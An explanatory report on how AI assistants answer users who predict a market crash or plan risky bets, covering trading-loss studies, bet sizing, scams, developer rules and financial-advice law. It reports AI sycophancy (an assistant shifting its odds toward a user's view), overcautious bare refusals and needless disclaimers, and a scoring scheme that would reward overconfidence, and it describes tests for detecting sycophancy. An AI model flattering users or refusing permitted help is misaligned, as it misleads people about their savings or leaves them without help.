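There were serious reasons to worry. According to ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026), AI companies were borrowing heavily to build data centers, interest rates were likely to rise, newly elected Democrats were promising tougher rules, and the chipmaker Nvidia faced a major scandal. David Trainer, the head of an investment research firm, said the bubble was popping and had "much further to go". On December 4, Xinhua reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been roughly flat for two months at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal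 target.

Other professionals were just as confident that the fall would pass. *Stock market correction?* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley predicted the index would end 2027 at 8,700, and Steve Chiavarone of Federated Hermes predicted 10,000. The gain implied by Wilson's target rose from 15% when he set it to 26% by the end of the same week, only because the index had fallen. An assistant shouldn't answer a prediction of collapse by quoting forecasts like these, since they are no better supported than Trainer's.

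The index then had its best week since April 2025, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). By December 1 it was back at 7,404, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Someone who sold everything on November 20 and bought it back on December 1 would have paid about 7% more than they sold it for. But the index fell again, to 7,297, on December 4, and someone who had sold at the October peak was still ahead. Two months of prices aren't enough to tell whether the bears or the bulls were right.

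International Business Times' *Nasdaq Entered Correction Territory* (2026) examined ten earlier corrections and found that the index often fell further in the following month but generally recovered over six months. Ten cases are too few for an assistant to promise a user that the same will happen again.

### A reply to "I'm selling everything"

An assistant could answer the user's message about AI, the dollar and the banks like this:

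> "The worries about AI spending are reasonable, and I can't rule out a crash. But it would be extremely unusual for the market to halve by June, and I'd put the chance at about 1%. A loss of 20% or more over the next year is more plausible, at roughly one in ten. I see no good evidence that hyperinflation or a banking collapse is close. What is this money for, and when will you need it? If you'll need some of it in the next few years, there's a good case for moving that part somewhere safer, whatever the market does. Could you live with the rest halving and taking ten years to recover? If you sell it all, you may owe tax, and you'll also have to decide when to buy back."

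The one-in-ten figure comes from the same assumptions as the one-year range for the S&P 500. Those assumptions give a chance of about 8% if volatility is 20% and about 12% if it is 24%. If the user insists that a crash is certain, the assistant should keep these figures unless the user offers new evidence.

Suppose the user replies that they have $300,000, all in shares, will retire in two years and couldn't manage with less than $210,000. If the shares halved, they would have $150,000, so the plan fails the test. With total savings W and a minimum need N, the largest fraction of the savings that can be in shares is

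2 × (1 − N / W) = 2 × (1 − 210,000 / 300,000) = 60%

With $180,000 in shares and $120,000 in safe assets, the user would have exactly $210,000 left if the shares halved in value. The user's prediction was probably wrong, but it exposed a real problem, and selling 40% of the shares would fix it without a market forecast. A 30-year-old with a secure job and the same savings might pass the test without selling anything.

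The assistant should also estimate the cost of selling everything. If the user bought the shares for $200,000 and they are now worth $300,000, a 15% tax on the gain would be $15,000. The market would then have to fall by 5% before the user could buy back as many shares. The user might have owed some of that tax later anyway, and may owe none in a retirement account, so the assistant should ask what kind of account it is.

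### When the user is frightened

A user who writes that they feel sick and are about to sell everything probably won't be helped by a page of statistics. The assistant should acknowledge that watching savings fall is frightening, which it can do without agreeing that a collapse is coming. It can then give one fact and ask one question, such as whether the user needs any of the money this year.

The next step should be small and easy to reverse. The user could set aside what they need for the coming year and leave the rest alone until they have slept and talked to someone they trust. People can change their minds within hours. During the rout in early November, small investors who had been selling bought more than $100 million of shares in the last ten minutes of trading, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026), though this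 doesn't show that buying back was wise.

Waiting is bad advice for a user who has borrowed to invest. If the user's shares fall far enough, the broker can sell them without asking, and the user could still owe money after the sale. The assistant should ask about borrowing before it suggests waiting and, if the user has a loan, help them find out how far prices can fall before the broker can sell.

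If the user sounds hopeless or mentions suicide, the assistant should leave the market question for later and ask directly whether they are safe. It should also give them a way to reach a person immediately, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States.

Some users will still want to sell after hearing the odds and the costs. That is their decision, and it may be sensible for someone who can't sleep while owning shares. The assistant can help them work out the tax, find an insured account or short-term government bonds for the money, and write down in advance what would make them buy back. If they follow a rule such as reinvesting a fifth of the money every three months, they don't have to recognize the market's bottom, as Grantham's readers would have had to do in October 2022.

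## Answering a confident plan to get rich

A user who expects to get rich can be as certain as one who expects a collapse, and may stake far more on being right. The user might write, "I have $20,000 saved and I'm putting all of it into this coin. It'll be up tenfold by summer." Others plan to use a share, an options strategy or a trading bot. The assistant can't rule out that the plan will work, but it can tell the user how people who tried similar plans have done.

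### How people who tried have done

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Over six years at those rates, $10,000 would have grown to about $26,900 in the market but only $19,100 for the busiest traders. They still made money, so many may have thought they were good at trading.

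Short-term trading has gone much worse, especially in derivatives, which are contracts such as options and futures whose value depends on another price. The table's Brazilian figures come from Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti's *Day trading for a living?*, and its Taiwanese figures come from a summary by CXO Advisory. The Indian figures come from Patankar and Rath's *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (2026), a study for India's securities regulator. The Block's *Nearly 1 million wallets are down $3.81 billion on Trump's memecoin* covers a cryptocurrency that Donald Trump launched in January 2025, and Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) covers a prediction market.

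| Traders | Number | Period | Share who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilians who day-traded share-index futures for at least 300 days | 1,551 | Began in 2013–2015 | 97% |
| Indian individuals trading share derivatives | 7.86 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | 87.7% |
| Taiwanese futures day traders | 3,470 | October 2007 to September 2008 | More than 80% |
| Wallets that bought Trump's coin | 1.48 million | January 2025 to June 2026 | 66% |
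| Polymarket accounts | 11,989 | May 7 to June 19, 2026 | 56% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because a trader with a small disadvantage is more likely to be behind the longer they trade. Suppose a trader's average daily loss is a twentieth of the standard deviation of their daily results. Their chance of being behind is about 56% after 10 days of trading, 81% after 300 days and 94% after 1,000. The typical user in Pew's data traded on only 10 days, so someone who is ahead after a few weeks has learned very little about their ability.

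LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?* reports that 19,646 people in Brazil took up this kind of trading, and most gave up before 300 days. Of the 1,551 who continued, only 0.4%, or about six people, earned more than a bank teller's $54 a day. The most successful earned $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, the t-statistic is (310 / 2,560) × √300, or about 2.1, which is unimpressive for the best of 1,551 people. Fewer people were successful among those who traded for longer, but that would happen even if their ability never changed, as the calculation for 10, 300 and 1,000 days shows. The Motley Fool UK's *Tempted by day trading?* (2019) instead concludes that people got worse with practice.

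The Indian traders lost an average of ₹117,000 each in a year, and about three-quarters of those whose incomes the regulator knew had declared incomes below ₹500,000. According to Outlook Money, 82.1% were behind even before paying costs, so costs were not the main problem. Also, 78% of traders held less than ₹100,000 in shares and share funds, including 35% who held none. This means most of the results can't be explained by people buying derivatives to protect shares they own, for whom a loss can be harmless.

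A user may say that they have made their mistakes and learned from them. Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports that about 90% of Indian traders who lost money two years in a row and kept trading lost money again the next year. This is about the same as the loss rate for all traders, so the experience doesn't seem to have helped.

A few people do have skill. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) ranked Taiwanese day traders by their results in each year from 1992 to 2006 and checked how they did the year after. The top 500 earned 0.379% a day after fees, while the lowest-ranked lost 0.289%. Less than 1% of day traders were predictably profitable.

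### Losses on coins and prediction markets

Someone who buys a coin after hearing that its price has soared is buying late. By the end of June 2026, fewer than 500,000 wallets, mostly those of early buyers, were up a total of $4.04 billion on Trump's coin. The wallets that lost were down $3.81 billion, including paper losses.

An assistant should be careful with figures like these, because people exaggerate them. Protos' *Over 50% of Pump Fun token traders lost money this month, report* corrects a claim that 96% of people trading coins from Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a coin, lost money in a month. In fact, 50.6% lost money, and another 45.6% gained $500 or less.

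Profits on small coins can also be hard to collect. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) examined a strategy of following teams that launch coins. Only 27% of the strategy's 947 positions reached its target selling price. Many of the others were still valued on paper at 60% to 90% of their cost, but could not be sold because the coin's reserve had drained away. A user should therefore check whether they can sell a coin before counting a gain on it.

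About 69% of Polymarket traders have lost money since 2022, according to a researcher Silverman, Popper and Patino interviewed for *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*. He and two co-authors later estimated that about 40% had made a profit (*Predictably Unprofitable*, Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), so the exact figure is uncertain. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of the gains.

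Many people who lost money were good at predicting events. Silverman and colleagues report that ordinary users picked the right outcome more often than bots did, but paid too much for their contracts. If someone pays 90 cents for each contract that pays $1 when they are right, and they are right 85% of the time, they lose an average of 5 cents per contract.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that people who accepted the prices on offer on Kalshi lost $583.5 million from July 2021 to May 2026. That is less than 2% of the $32 billion traded, but someone who bets the same money repeatedly loses that share, on average, each time.

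Advisor Perspectives (2026) calls the statistic that most Polymarket users lose "meaningless", because the same is true of betting and derivatives markets in general. This is a fair defense of Polymarket against its rivals, but it doesn't make a user who plans to pay the rent by trading there any less likely to lose money.

### Why most bets can lose when the average gains

Shares have been a good investment on average, but most individual shares have not. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) found that only 42.6% of American shares from 1926 to 2016 earned more over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. The most common lifetime result was a loss of 100%. Bessembinder's update to 2025, *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), covers 29,754 shares. Their average lifetime return was more than 30,000%, but the median was −6.9%, and 46 companies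 created half of the $91 trillion in shareholder wealth.

The average return is higher than the median for a share index too, but the gap is far larger for single shares because a few enormous winners pull up the average. Bessembinder simulated holding one randomly chosen share each month for 90 years, and this strategy did worse than the market in 96% of the simulations.

Compounding also creates skewness, even in a bet with favorable odds. Suppose a coin toss either raises a player's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average gain is 5% a round. But a win and a loss together leave the player with

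1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

of what they started with, which is a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 20 rounds, players who started with $1,000 have an average of about $2,650, while the typical player, with ten wins and ten losses, has about $350. Only one player in four is ahead.

If 10,000 people played, about 13 would win at least 17 times and finish with $213,000 or more. They might post their results online and explain their method, while most of the 7,500 who lost money would keep quiet. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes the same point about shares, that people lucky enough to buy Xerox or Apple early ended up richer than people who knew what they were doing. When a user mentions a friend who got rich from a coin, the assistant can accept that the story is true and ask how many other people tried the same thing.

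### Bet size and leverage

The same gamble becomes a good one if the player stakes less each time. In this table, a stake above 100% means the player borrowed to bet.

| Share of wealth staked | After a win | After a loss | Average change per round | Typical change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5% | −4% | +0.5% | +0.4% |
| 25% | +12.5% | −10% | +1.25% | +0.6% |
| 50% | +25% | −20% | +2.5% | 0% |
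| 100% | +50% | −40% | +5% | −5% |
| 200% | +100% | −80% | +10% | −37% |
| 250% | +125% | −100% | +12.5% | Ruin at the first loss |

The average improves with every increase in the stake, but typical growth peaks at 25%. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the general rule in 1956. If a bet gains b per dollar with probability p and otherwise loses a per dollar, the stake that makes wealth grow fastest is

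p / a − (1 − p) / b = 0.5 / 0.4 − 0.5 / 0.5 = 25%

The best stake is very sensitive to p, the chance of winning. If p is 45% instead of 50%, the best stake falls to 2.5%, and a player who keeps staking 25% will slowly lose money. If the player has no edge, the best stake is zero.

Suppose the coin in the user's message will either rise tenfold or become worthless. The bet is fair if the chance of success is 10%. If the user has good reasons to think the chance is 20%, the formula gives a stake of 0.2 − 0.8 / 9, or about 11% of the user's $20,000, which is roughly $2,200. Staking all of it would be right only if success were certain.

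Borrowing can ruin someone whose forecast is correct. Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, which have no expiry date and let people bet many times what they have deposited. If losses use up the deposit, the exchange closes the position. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns against treating this sudden loss as if it were a small regular fee. With 20 times leverage, a 5% fall wipes out the deposit. A coin with daily volatility of 4% has about a 60% chance of falling that far at some point in a week, and it could still finish the week higher.

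Options can similarly lose money for a user whose prediction was right. Suppose a share costs $100, and a user pays $4 for the right to buy it at $110 within a month. If the share ends the month at $112, the user was right about a 12% rise, but the option is worth only $2, so they have lost half their money. Selling options can look much safer than it is. A strategy that earns $100 in 95% of months and loses $2,500 in the other 5% loses an average of $30 a month, yet 54% of the people who use it will have no losing months in their first year.

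### "An AI can trade for me"

Some trading bots make a lot of money, including the one that turned $35 into nearly $2 million on Kalshi. Silverman and colleagues found that Polymarket accounts that traded as fast as bots had made a combined $131 million since early 2025, but 823 accounts earned most of it and most of the bots lost money. People who own successful bots have little reason to sell them, so a user who buys a bot will probably be trading against better ones.

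An assistant should also look closely at a bot's trading record. The bot in *Hour-Aware Adaptive Risk Management for Autonomous Memecoin Trading on Solana DEXs* (2026) traded small coins for 15 days, winning 40.5% of its 190 trades and at one point losing 12 in a row. About three trades produced all of its profit, so with slightly worse luck it would have lost money. If a user is considering a bot, the assistant should ask for its live results after costs, including the results of customers who quit, and ask who would hold the money.

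Fraudsters make the same promise. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, found that a South African company called Mirror Trading International took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people in the United States. The company had told them a bot would trade for them. In 2024 the commission warned the public that AI can't predict the future or sudden market changes.

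In December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused a group of supposed investment clubs and crypto platforms of taking at least $14 million from small investors. The SEC alleged that the clubs won people's trust in WhatsApp groups with tips they said came from AI, then sent investors to platforms where no trading took place. The Federal Trade Commission says Americans reported losing $5.7 billion in 2024 to investment scams, with or without AI. The true losses were probably higher, since many victims don't report them.

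### When it looks like a scam

Suppose a user writes, "My AI bot pays 1% a day, guaranteed. I just have to pay a 15% tax to the platform before I can withdraw." An assistant should be much more direct about this than about a market forecast. It should say that this looks like a scam and that the user shouldn't send any more money. Nobody can guarantee such a return, and scammers often demand a payment before a withdrawal to take more money from someone who has already lost some.

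Simple arithmetic can help if the user has doubts. At 1% a day, $1,000 would become almost $38,000 in a year, so someone who could really earn that would soon have no need for other people's savings. The Medallion fund, which has perhaps the best record in investing history, made about 0.2% per trading day before fees.

The user may reply that they have already withdrawn $200 without trouble. Fraudsters often allow a small withdrawal because it persuades people to deposit more, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the rest of the money is there. The balance on the platform's screen doesn't show it either.

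If the user has already paid, the assistant should tell them to contact their bank, card company or crypto exchange immediately, save the messages and payment records, and report the fraud to the police or the national reporting service. If they gave anyone remote access to a device or shared a password, they should disconnect the device and change their passwords on a different device. The assistant should also warn them that people who offer to recover the money for a fee are often running a second scam. It shouldn't scold them, because shame can keep people from telling their bank or family.

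Many cases are less clear. The word "AI" in an advertisement doesn't show whether an offer is fraudulent, since real companies do sell trading software. The user can look up the company in the regulator's official register and call the number listed there rather than the one in the advertisement, because fraudsters sometimes copy the name of a genuine firm.

### Why a lecture is the wrong answer

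Some concentrated bets are reasonable. Bessembinder notes that because returns are skewed, someone who particularly values a small chance of a huge gain could be justified in holding only a few shares, and that anyone who can pick the winners in advance can earn large rewards. There is also evidence of skill in some markets. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) found that Kalshi election traders who made more than 5,000 trades in the month before the 2024 vote had the highest returns, while people who traded once had the lowest.

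Other people bet because they enjoy it. The typical Polymarket user in Pew's data spent a little over $600 in six weeks and lost less than $2, which is cheaper than most hobbies. An adult who can afford to lose the money doesn't need an edge to justify betting, just as they wouldn't need one to buy a lottery ticket. But the most active tenth or so of users typically lost about $140, and a third of them lost more than $1,000. An assistant can learn more from how much someone is risking than from the fact that they are gambling.

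Lecturing may also make things worse. In 1993 William Miller and colleagues found that the more counselors confronted problem drinkers, the more those clients drank a year later. That was a small study of a different problem, and the counselors may have confronted the most difficult clients more. Still, a user who feels insulted can leave and ask someone who is selling the coin.

The assistant should be more concerned if the user is borrowing to bet, hiding losses from their family, or raising stakes to win money back. It should say plainly that these are signs of a gambling problem, suggest a gambling helpline, and not help them find a bigger bet.

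### A reply to "I'm putting all of it in"

An assistant could answer the user with $20,000 like this:

> "It could go up tenfold, and I can explain how to buy it. But somebody has to sell you those coins at today's price. What do you know that they don't? If it's something you saw online, they've probably seen it too. With a coin like this, you could well lose everything you put in. How long did it take you to save the $20,000, and is any of it for rent, debts or emergencies? It's your decision, and if you still want to try, you could put in an amount you'd be all right losing. With $1,000, a tenfold rise would give you $10,000, and if the coin went to zero you'd still have $19,000."

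The question about the seller matters because a seller's willingness to trade is evidence about whether the trade is a good one. Crane and Strumpf cite a theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, who showed in 1982 that rational traders who start with the same beliefs wouldn't trade at all, because each would wonder why the other wanted to. Real people trade for many other reasons, such as needing cash, but the other side does sometimes know more. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on an American and Israeli strike on Iran in the hours before it happened in February 2026. The accounts bought some of their contracts for as little as 10 cents, and the sellers may have thought that was a good price.

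The user might answer, "A streamer with two million followers says it's about to take off." The assistant can point out that two million people have heard the same tip, and that the streamer may own the coin and profit when followers buy it. The tip gives the user no edge, so the best amount to bet for making money is zero. Anything the user bets beyond that is spending on entertainment, and the user should budget for it that way.

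*"I've repaired these machines for 15 years, and every hospital I visit is switching to this company's model."* This is a much better answer because the user may have noticed something that most investors haven't, although the price may already reflect it. The assistant can help them check whether the company's sales figures show the same change, and how much investors already expect the company to grow. The user could be right about the machines and still lose money on the shares, so even a sound idea supports a modest stake and not their whole savings.

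If the user says, "I don't care, I'm still putting in all $20,000," the assistant can explain once more what losing the money would mean. Someone who saves $400 a month would need more than four years to replace it. The assistant should then answer the question about how to buy, explain the fees, and warn against borrowing to buy more. It can also suggest that the user write down now when they would sell and how much more, if anything, they would put in after a loss, because both decisions will be harder once the price starts moving.

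## What developers' rules and financial law require

An assistant that discusses whether someone should sell a fund has to follow its developer's rules, and financial law may also regulate the discussion. Developers' rules are mostly about honesty and respect for the user's choices, while financial law deals more with whether advice is meant for one person or for everybody.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

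On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask the model to take a side, but it shouldn't assume they want it to just because of what it thinks they hope to hear. So the model can give the best case for a rally to a user who asks for it, but it should give a user who only sounds bullish the same odds as anyone else.

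OpenAI also tells the model to leave decisions to the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which the model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but may not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. If a user wants to sell everything after the market falls, the model can mention the costs and should then help. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, the company takes this approach because it values human autonomy and does not want to settle moral questions for everyone.

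Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, and not to tell even white lies. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest, and it should respect their right to make their own choices. Anthropic also lists needless caveats and unrequested lectures among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

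These principles don't cover how to make a forecast. A model could give a strategist's year-end target as its honest estimate, avoid flattery and leave the decision to the user, and still make a poor forecast.

### Where the rules fit forecasts badly

In the previous version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed predictions among the things a model should be uncertain about, but told it to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless someone asked for them. Words like "likely" are too vague for a market forecast, though they may be fine for a doubtful fact. The advice against percentages was only a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the document, and the context of a question could override it. Someone who asks where the S&P 500 will be in a year is arguably asking for numbers. In 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and told the model to adapt its style to what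 people prefer, which should leave more room for numbers.

The 2025 version also ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Suppose these earn 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the market has a 64% chance of rising over the year. The average scores are

confident "it will rise": 0.64 × 4 + 0.36 × 0 = 2.56

hedged "it will probably rise": 0.64 × 3 + 0.36 × 1 = 2.28

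Giving no answer earns 2 points, so the overconfident reply scores highest even though it will be wrong more than a third of the time. OpenAI ranked the outcomes without assigning points, and added that the model should still express uncertainty. A heavier penalty for confident mistakes would reverse the result. A developer who turned such a ranking into a training reward would need to choose the points carefully or use the Brier score.

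Google and xAI have published less that is relevant to how a forecast should be worded. Google tells people in its terms not to rely on its AI services for financial advice, and its December 2024 policy bars them from using the services to make deceptive claims of financial expertise. xAI's January 2025 acceptable-use policy restricts high-stakes automated decisions that affect people's legal or material rights. These rules are mainly for users and businesses, so they don't show how Gemini or Grok should reply to someone who expects a crash.

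### Developers' rules on licensed advice

In 2025, OpenAI gave an example of how a model should answer "should I buy Acme stock?" In the approved reply, the model says it can't give direct financial advice, notes that index funds suit most people better than individual shares, and suggests a licensed professional. It then offers to make the case for and against Acme. OpenAI marked another reply as a violation because the model said only that it wasn't a licensed adviser and that the answer depends on the user's goals.

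The approved reply is much better. Only developers, not users, could change the rule behind it. A licensed firm could build an advice service on the model, but a user who wrote "skip the disclaimer and just tell me" was not supposed to get a different answer. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules in the new version are still defaults that users or developers can change.

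Separate usage policies bind the people and businesses that use a model. In October 2025 OpenAI barred them from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under Anthropic's policy of September 2025, a business that uses Claude to give consumers investment advice must have a qualified professional review the advice and disclose that it used AI.

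Anthropic's two documents are in tension here. The constitution encourages Claude to give frank advice that fits a person's situation instead of being defensively cautious. Fitting advice to the person makes it more useful, but it can also turn general information into a recommendation that the law regulates.

### The line in the EU and the UK

In EU law, investment advice means a personal recommendation about a transaction in financial instruments, such as shares or funds. Under a 2017 regulation, a recommendation is personal if the adviser presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on their circumstances. The recommendation must also concern a particular instrument, for example by telling the person to buy, sell or hold it. Advice issued exclusively to the public doesn't count, and neither does general advice about a type of investment. Advice given to one person over the internet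 can count. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have also covered personalized advice on cryptocurrencies.

A disclaimer alone doesn't keep a reply from counting as investment advice. Under guidance from European regulators, a firm that says it isn't giving advice can still be giving it if it presents an investment as suitable for the client.

UK law uses the same idea of a personal recommendation, but mostly for firms already authorized by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Since 2018, many of those firms have needed permission for investment advice only when they make personal recommendations. An unauthorized firm faces a broader test. It covers advising an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice ignores the investor's circumstances. A chatbot's developer is usually unauthorized, so avoiding personal details may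 not be enough to keep it outside the rules.

The FCA's stated view is less strict. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, the FCA said in August 2026 that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, while tools built specifically to give financial advice probably would be. This distinction is practical, but the legal definition depends on the advice given as well as the product's purpose. A court might therefore disagree with the FCA about a general chatbot that regularly told people which funds to sell.

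### The American exclusion for publishers

The US definition is wider. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is someone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. SEC staff have long interpreted this to include advice about market trends and how much to hold in shares, so someone can be an adviser without naming a particular investment.

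Congress excluded publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation" from the definition of an investment adviser. The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of several offenses, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. The Court ruled that he could, because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. It also looked at whether they were disinterested rather than promotional, and whether they appeared regularly rather than in response to particular market events. Three justices agreed with the result but would have based it on the right to free speech.

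A chatbot fits this exclusion awkwardly. If a user types only a company's name and gets the same answer as anyone else, the reply resembles a newsletter. But the chatbot writes it on request for one reader, which is hard to describe as regular circulation. If the user has also said that they are 63, have $300,000 in shares and will retire in two years, the exchange looks much more like a meeting with an adviser. The resemblance is stronger still if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

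A developer could also argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of advising on securities, or that a monthly subscription isn't payment for investment advice. The second argument is weaker, because the SEC reads "compensation" broadly. Giving advice through software is not a defense, since the SEC has special registration rules for advisers that work through interactive websites. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, but the proposal concerned brokers and advisers, so withdrawing it did not settle how the law treats general chatbots.

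### Four sentences, from a fact to an instruction

Suppose an assistant writes each of these sentences to a user who has said they own the fictional Acme Growth Fund and will retire in two years.

| Sentence | EU | UK, from an unauthorized firm | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stocks have fallen in about a quarter of years." | Information | Information | Information |
| "Money you'll need within two years is usually safer outside shares." | General advice, not regulated | General advice, not regulated | May be advice about securities |
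| "The Acme Growth Fund is overpriced." | Probably not a personal recommendation | May be regulated advice | Advice about a security's value, which a publisher could give |
| "Sell your fund today." | Personal recommendation | Regulated advice | Personal advice about a security |

The first sentence is a fact about the past, and the user can draw their own conclusion. The second depends on when the user needs the money but names no investment. That omission matters more in Europe than in the United States. The third is an opinion about one fund. A columnist could publish it, but an assistant that gives it to someone who owns the fund may be implying that they should sell.

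The last sentence is the kind of advice that all three places regulate, though in the United States the developer would still have to meet the other parts of the definition, such as being paid for advice. It also has the least evidence behind it, because "today" implies a forecast that the assistant can't support. Saying "I'd sell your fund today, but this isn't financial advice" has the same problem.

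An assistant can be very helpful without recommending a particular investment. In Europe, it can probably calculate, as general information, how much someone can hold in shares and still cope if they halve in value, and let the user vary the size of the fall. Adding "So sell $120,000 of your Acme fund" would turn this into a recommendation about a particular investment. American law is less clear, because the calculation is already about how much to hold in shares.

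### What users believe about their protection

The FCA surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. International Adviser reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on what an AI told them. 32% thought they could get compensation from the UK's official schemes if that decision went badly. More trusted AI tools (56%) than the traditional press (46%) or social media influencers (29%).

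In the same survey, 73% accepted that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check the sources it cites. If these figures all cover the same people, at least 24% (86 + 38 − 100) understood the need to check sources and would still decide on AI output alone. People may act differently with their savings than they say they would in a survey, but the mistaken belief about regulation is a problem either way.

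PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults, about 28 million people, had used AI for money questions in the previous year. It also reports that the FCA's Mills Review found more than a quarter of UK consumers trust ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice.

### Empty disclaimers or real protection

One complaint about these rules is that they make assistants less useful. A developer takes on legal risk when its assistant gives specific advice, but loses little when the assistant tells everyone to see a professional. That caution leaves users with less help. An FCA survey in 2024 found that only about 9% of UK adults had received regulated financial advice in the previous year, so most people told to "consult a financial adviser" are unlikely to do so.

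The complaint is fair about many of the disclaimers but less fair about the law. No rule described here requires a warning after the statement "stocks have fallen in about a quarter of years". OpenAI marked the bare refusal about Acme as a violation, so an assistant that refuses this way is more cautious than its developer asked it to be.

The case for regulation is that someone should be responsible when advice harms a person. PYMNTS notes that a licensed adviser owes clients a duty of care, carries insurance and answers to a regulator. Users of a general chatbot have no comparable way to get compensation. A chatbot could also give the same bad advice to far more people than a single adviser could reach.

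This protection is about whether advice suits the client, and has little to do with forecasting. An adviser who recommends a sensible mix of shares and bonds doesn't normally owe compensation just because the market then falls. But the adviser does have to ask about debts, taxes and when the client will need the money. A chatbot that knows only what the user has typed can easily miss these. This is a good reason to restrict advice like "sell your fund today", but much less of a reason to discourage an assistant from giving odds.

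In December 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published rules that let authorized firms offer "targeted support", a level of help between general information and full advice. Under the rules, which were planned to start in April 2026, firms can suggest a product or action designed for a group of people in similar circumstances. An AI developer would need authorization to offer this itself.

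A disclaimer from a general assistant is worth including when it tells users something they might otherwise get wrong. "I'm not a regulated adviser, so you probably couldn't claim compensation if this went badly" would correct the mistaken belief held by 32% of the young investors. The assistant needs to say this only once, in a conversation where someone is about to move their savings.

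## Testing whether an assistant answers well

An assistant can follow its developer's rules and the law and still give people inaccurate odds. Anyone responsible for an assistant, such as a bank that adds one to its app, needs to test it, and reading a few good answers isn't enough. Most of the test takes a few days and requires no knowledge of finance. Checking the assistant's forecast ranges takes longer because the tester has to wait for the outcomes.

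### Collecting real claims

Testers tend to write clearer questions than users do, and a test that uses only clear questions will probably make an assistant look better than it is. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write requests for help with spending and investing, gave the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated a lifetime of following its answers. The advice led to sharp cuts in spending after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them. Spending was steadier when the researchers used a structured request of their own instead.

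Researchers have also studied larger collections of real questions. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (2024), Blankespoor, Croom and Grant analyzed 40,000 questions that investors had asked a chatbot. An article from HEC Paris describes a study of more than 1.7 million stock queries on a Chinese AI platform, where many users began with broad questions and became more specific over time. A test should include both broad and specific questions.

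The test should also include users who ask only for support for a view, such as "give me five reasons the market will crash". *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can get even an unbiased chatbot to confirm what they want to believe. After the assistant gives its reasons, the tester can ask how likely a crash is and check that giving them hasn't changed its estimate.

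The tester should draw claims at random from such a collection and report results separately for each type of claim. Otherwise, good answers to easy questions about the next interest-rate decision could hide poor answers about share prices.

### Writing each claim both ways

For each claim, the tester writes a bullish and a bearish version, both without evidence, and gives them to the assistant in separate conversations. For example, one user is sure the market is about to rise sharply, and the other is sure it is about to crash. Both then ask for the chance that the S&P 500 will be lower in a year.

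Suppose the assistant tells the bullish user 20% and the bearish user 36%. Neither user gave it a reason to change its estimate, so the answers should match, and the 16-point gap is a sign of sycophancy. Asking the question neutrally can reveal an optimistic lean. If the assistant then answers 27% when past returns and option prices imply 36% to 40%, it is too bullish even without pressure from the user.

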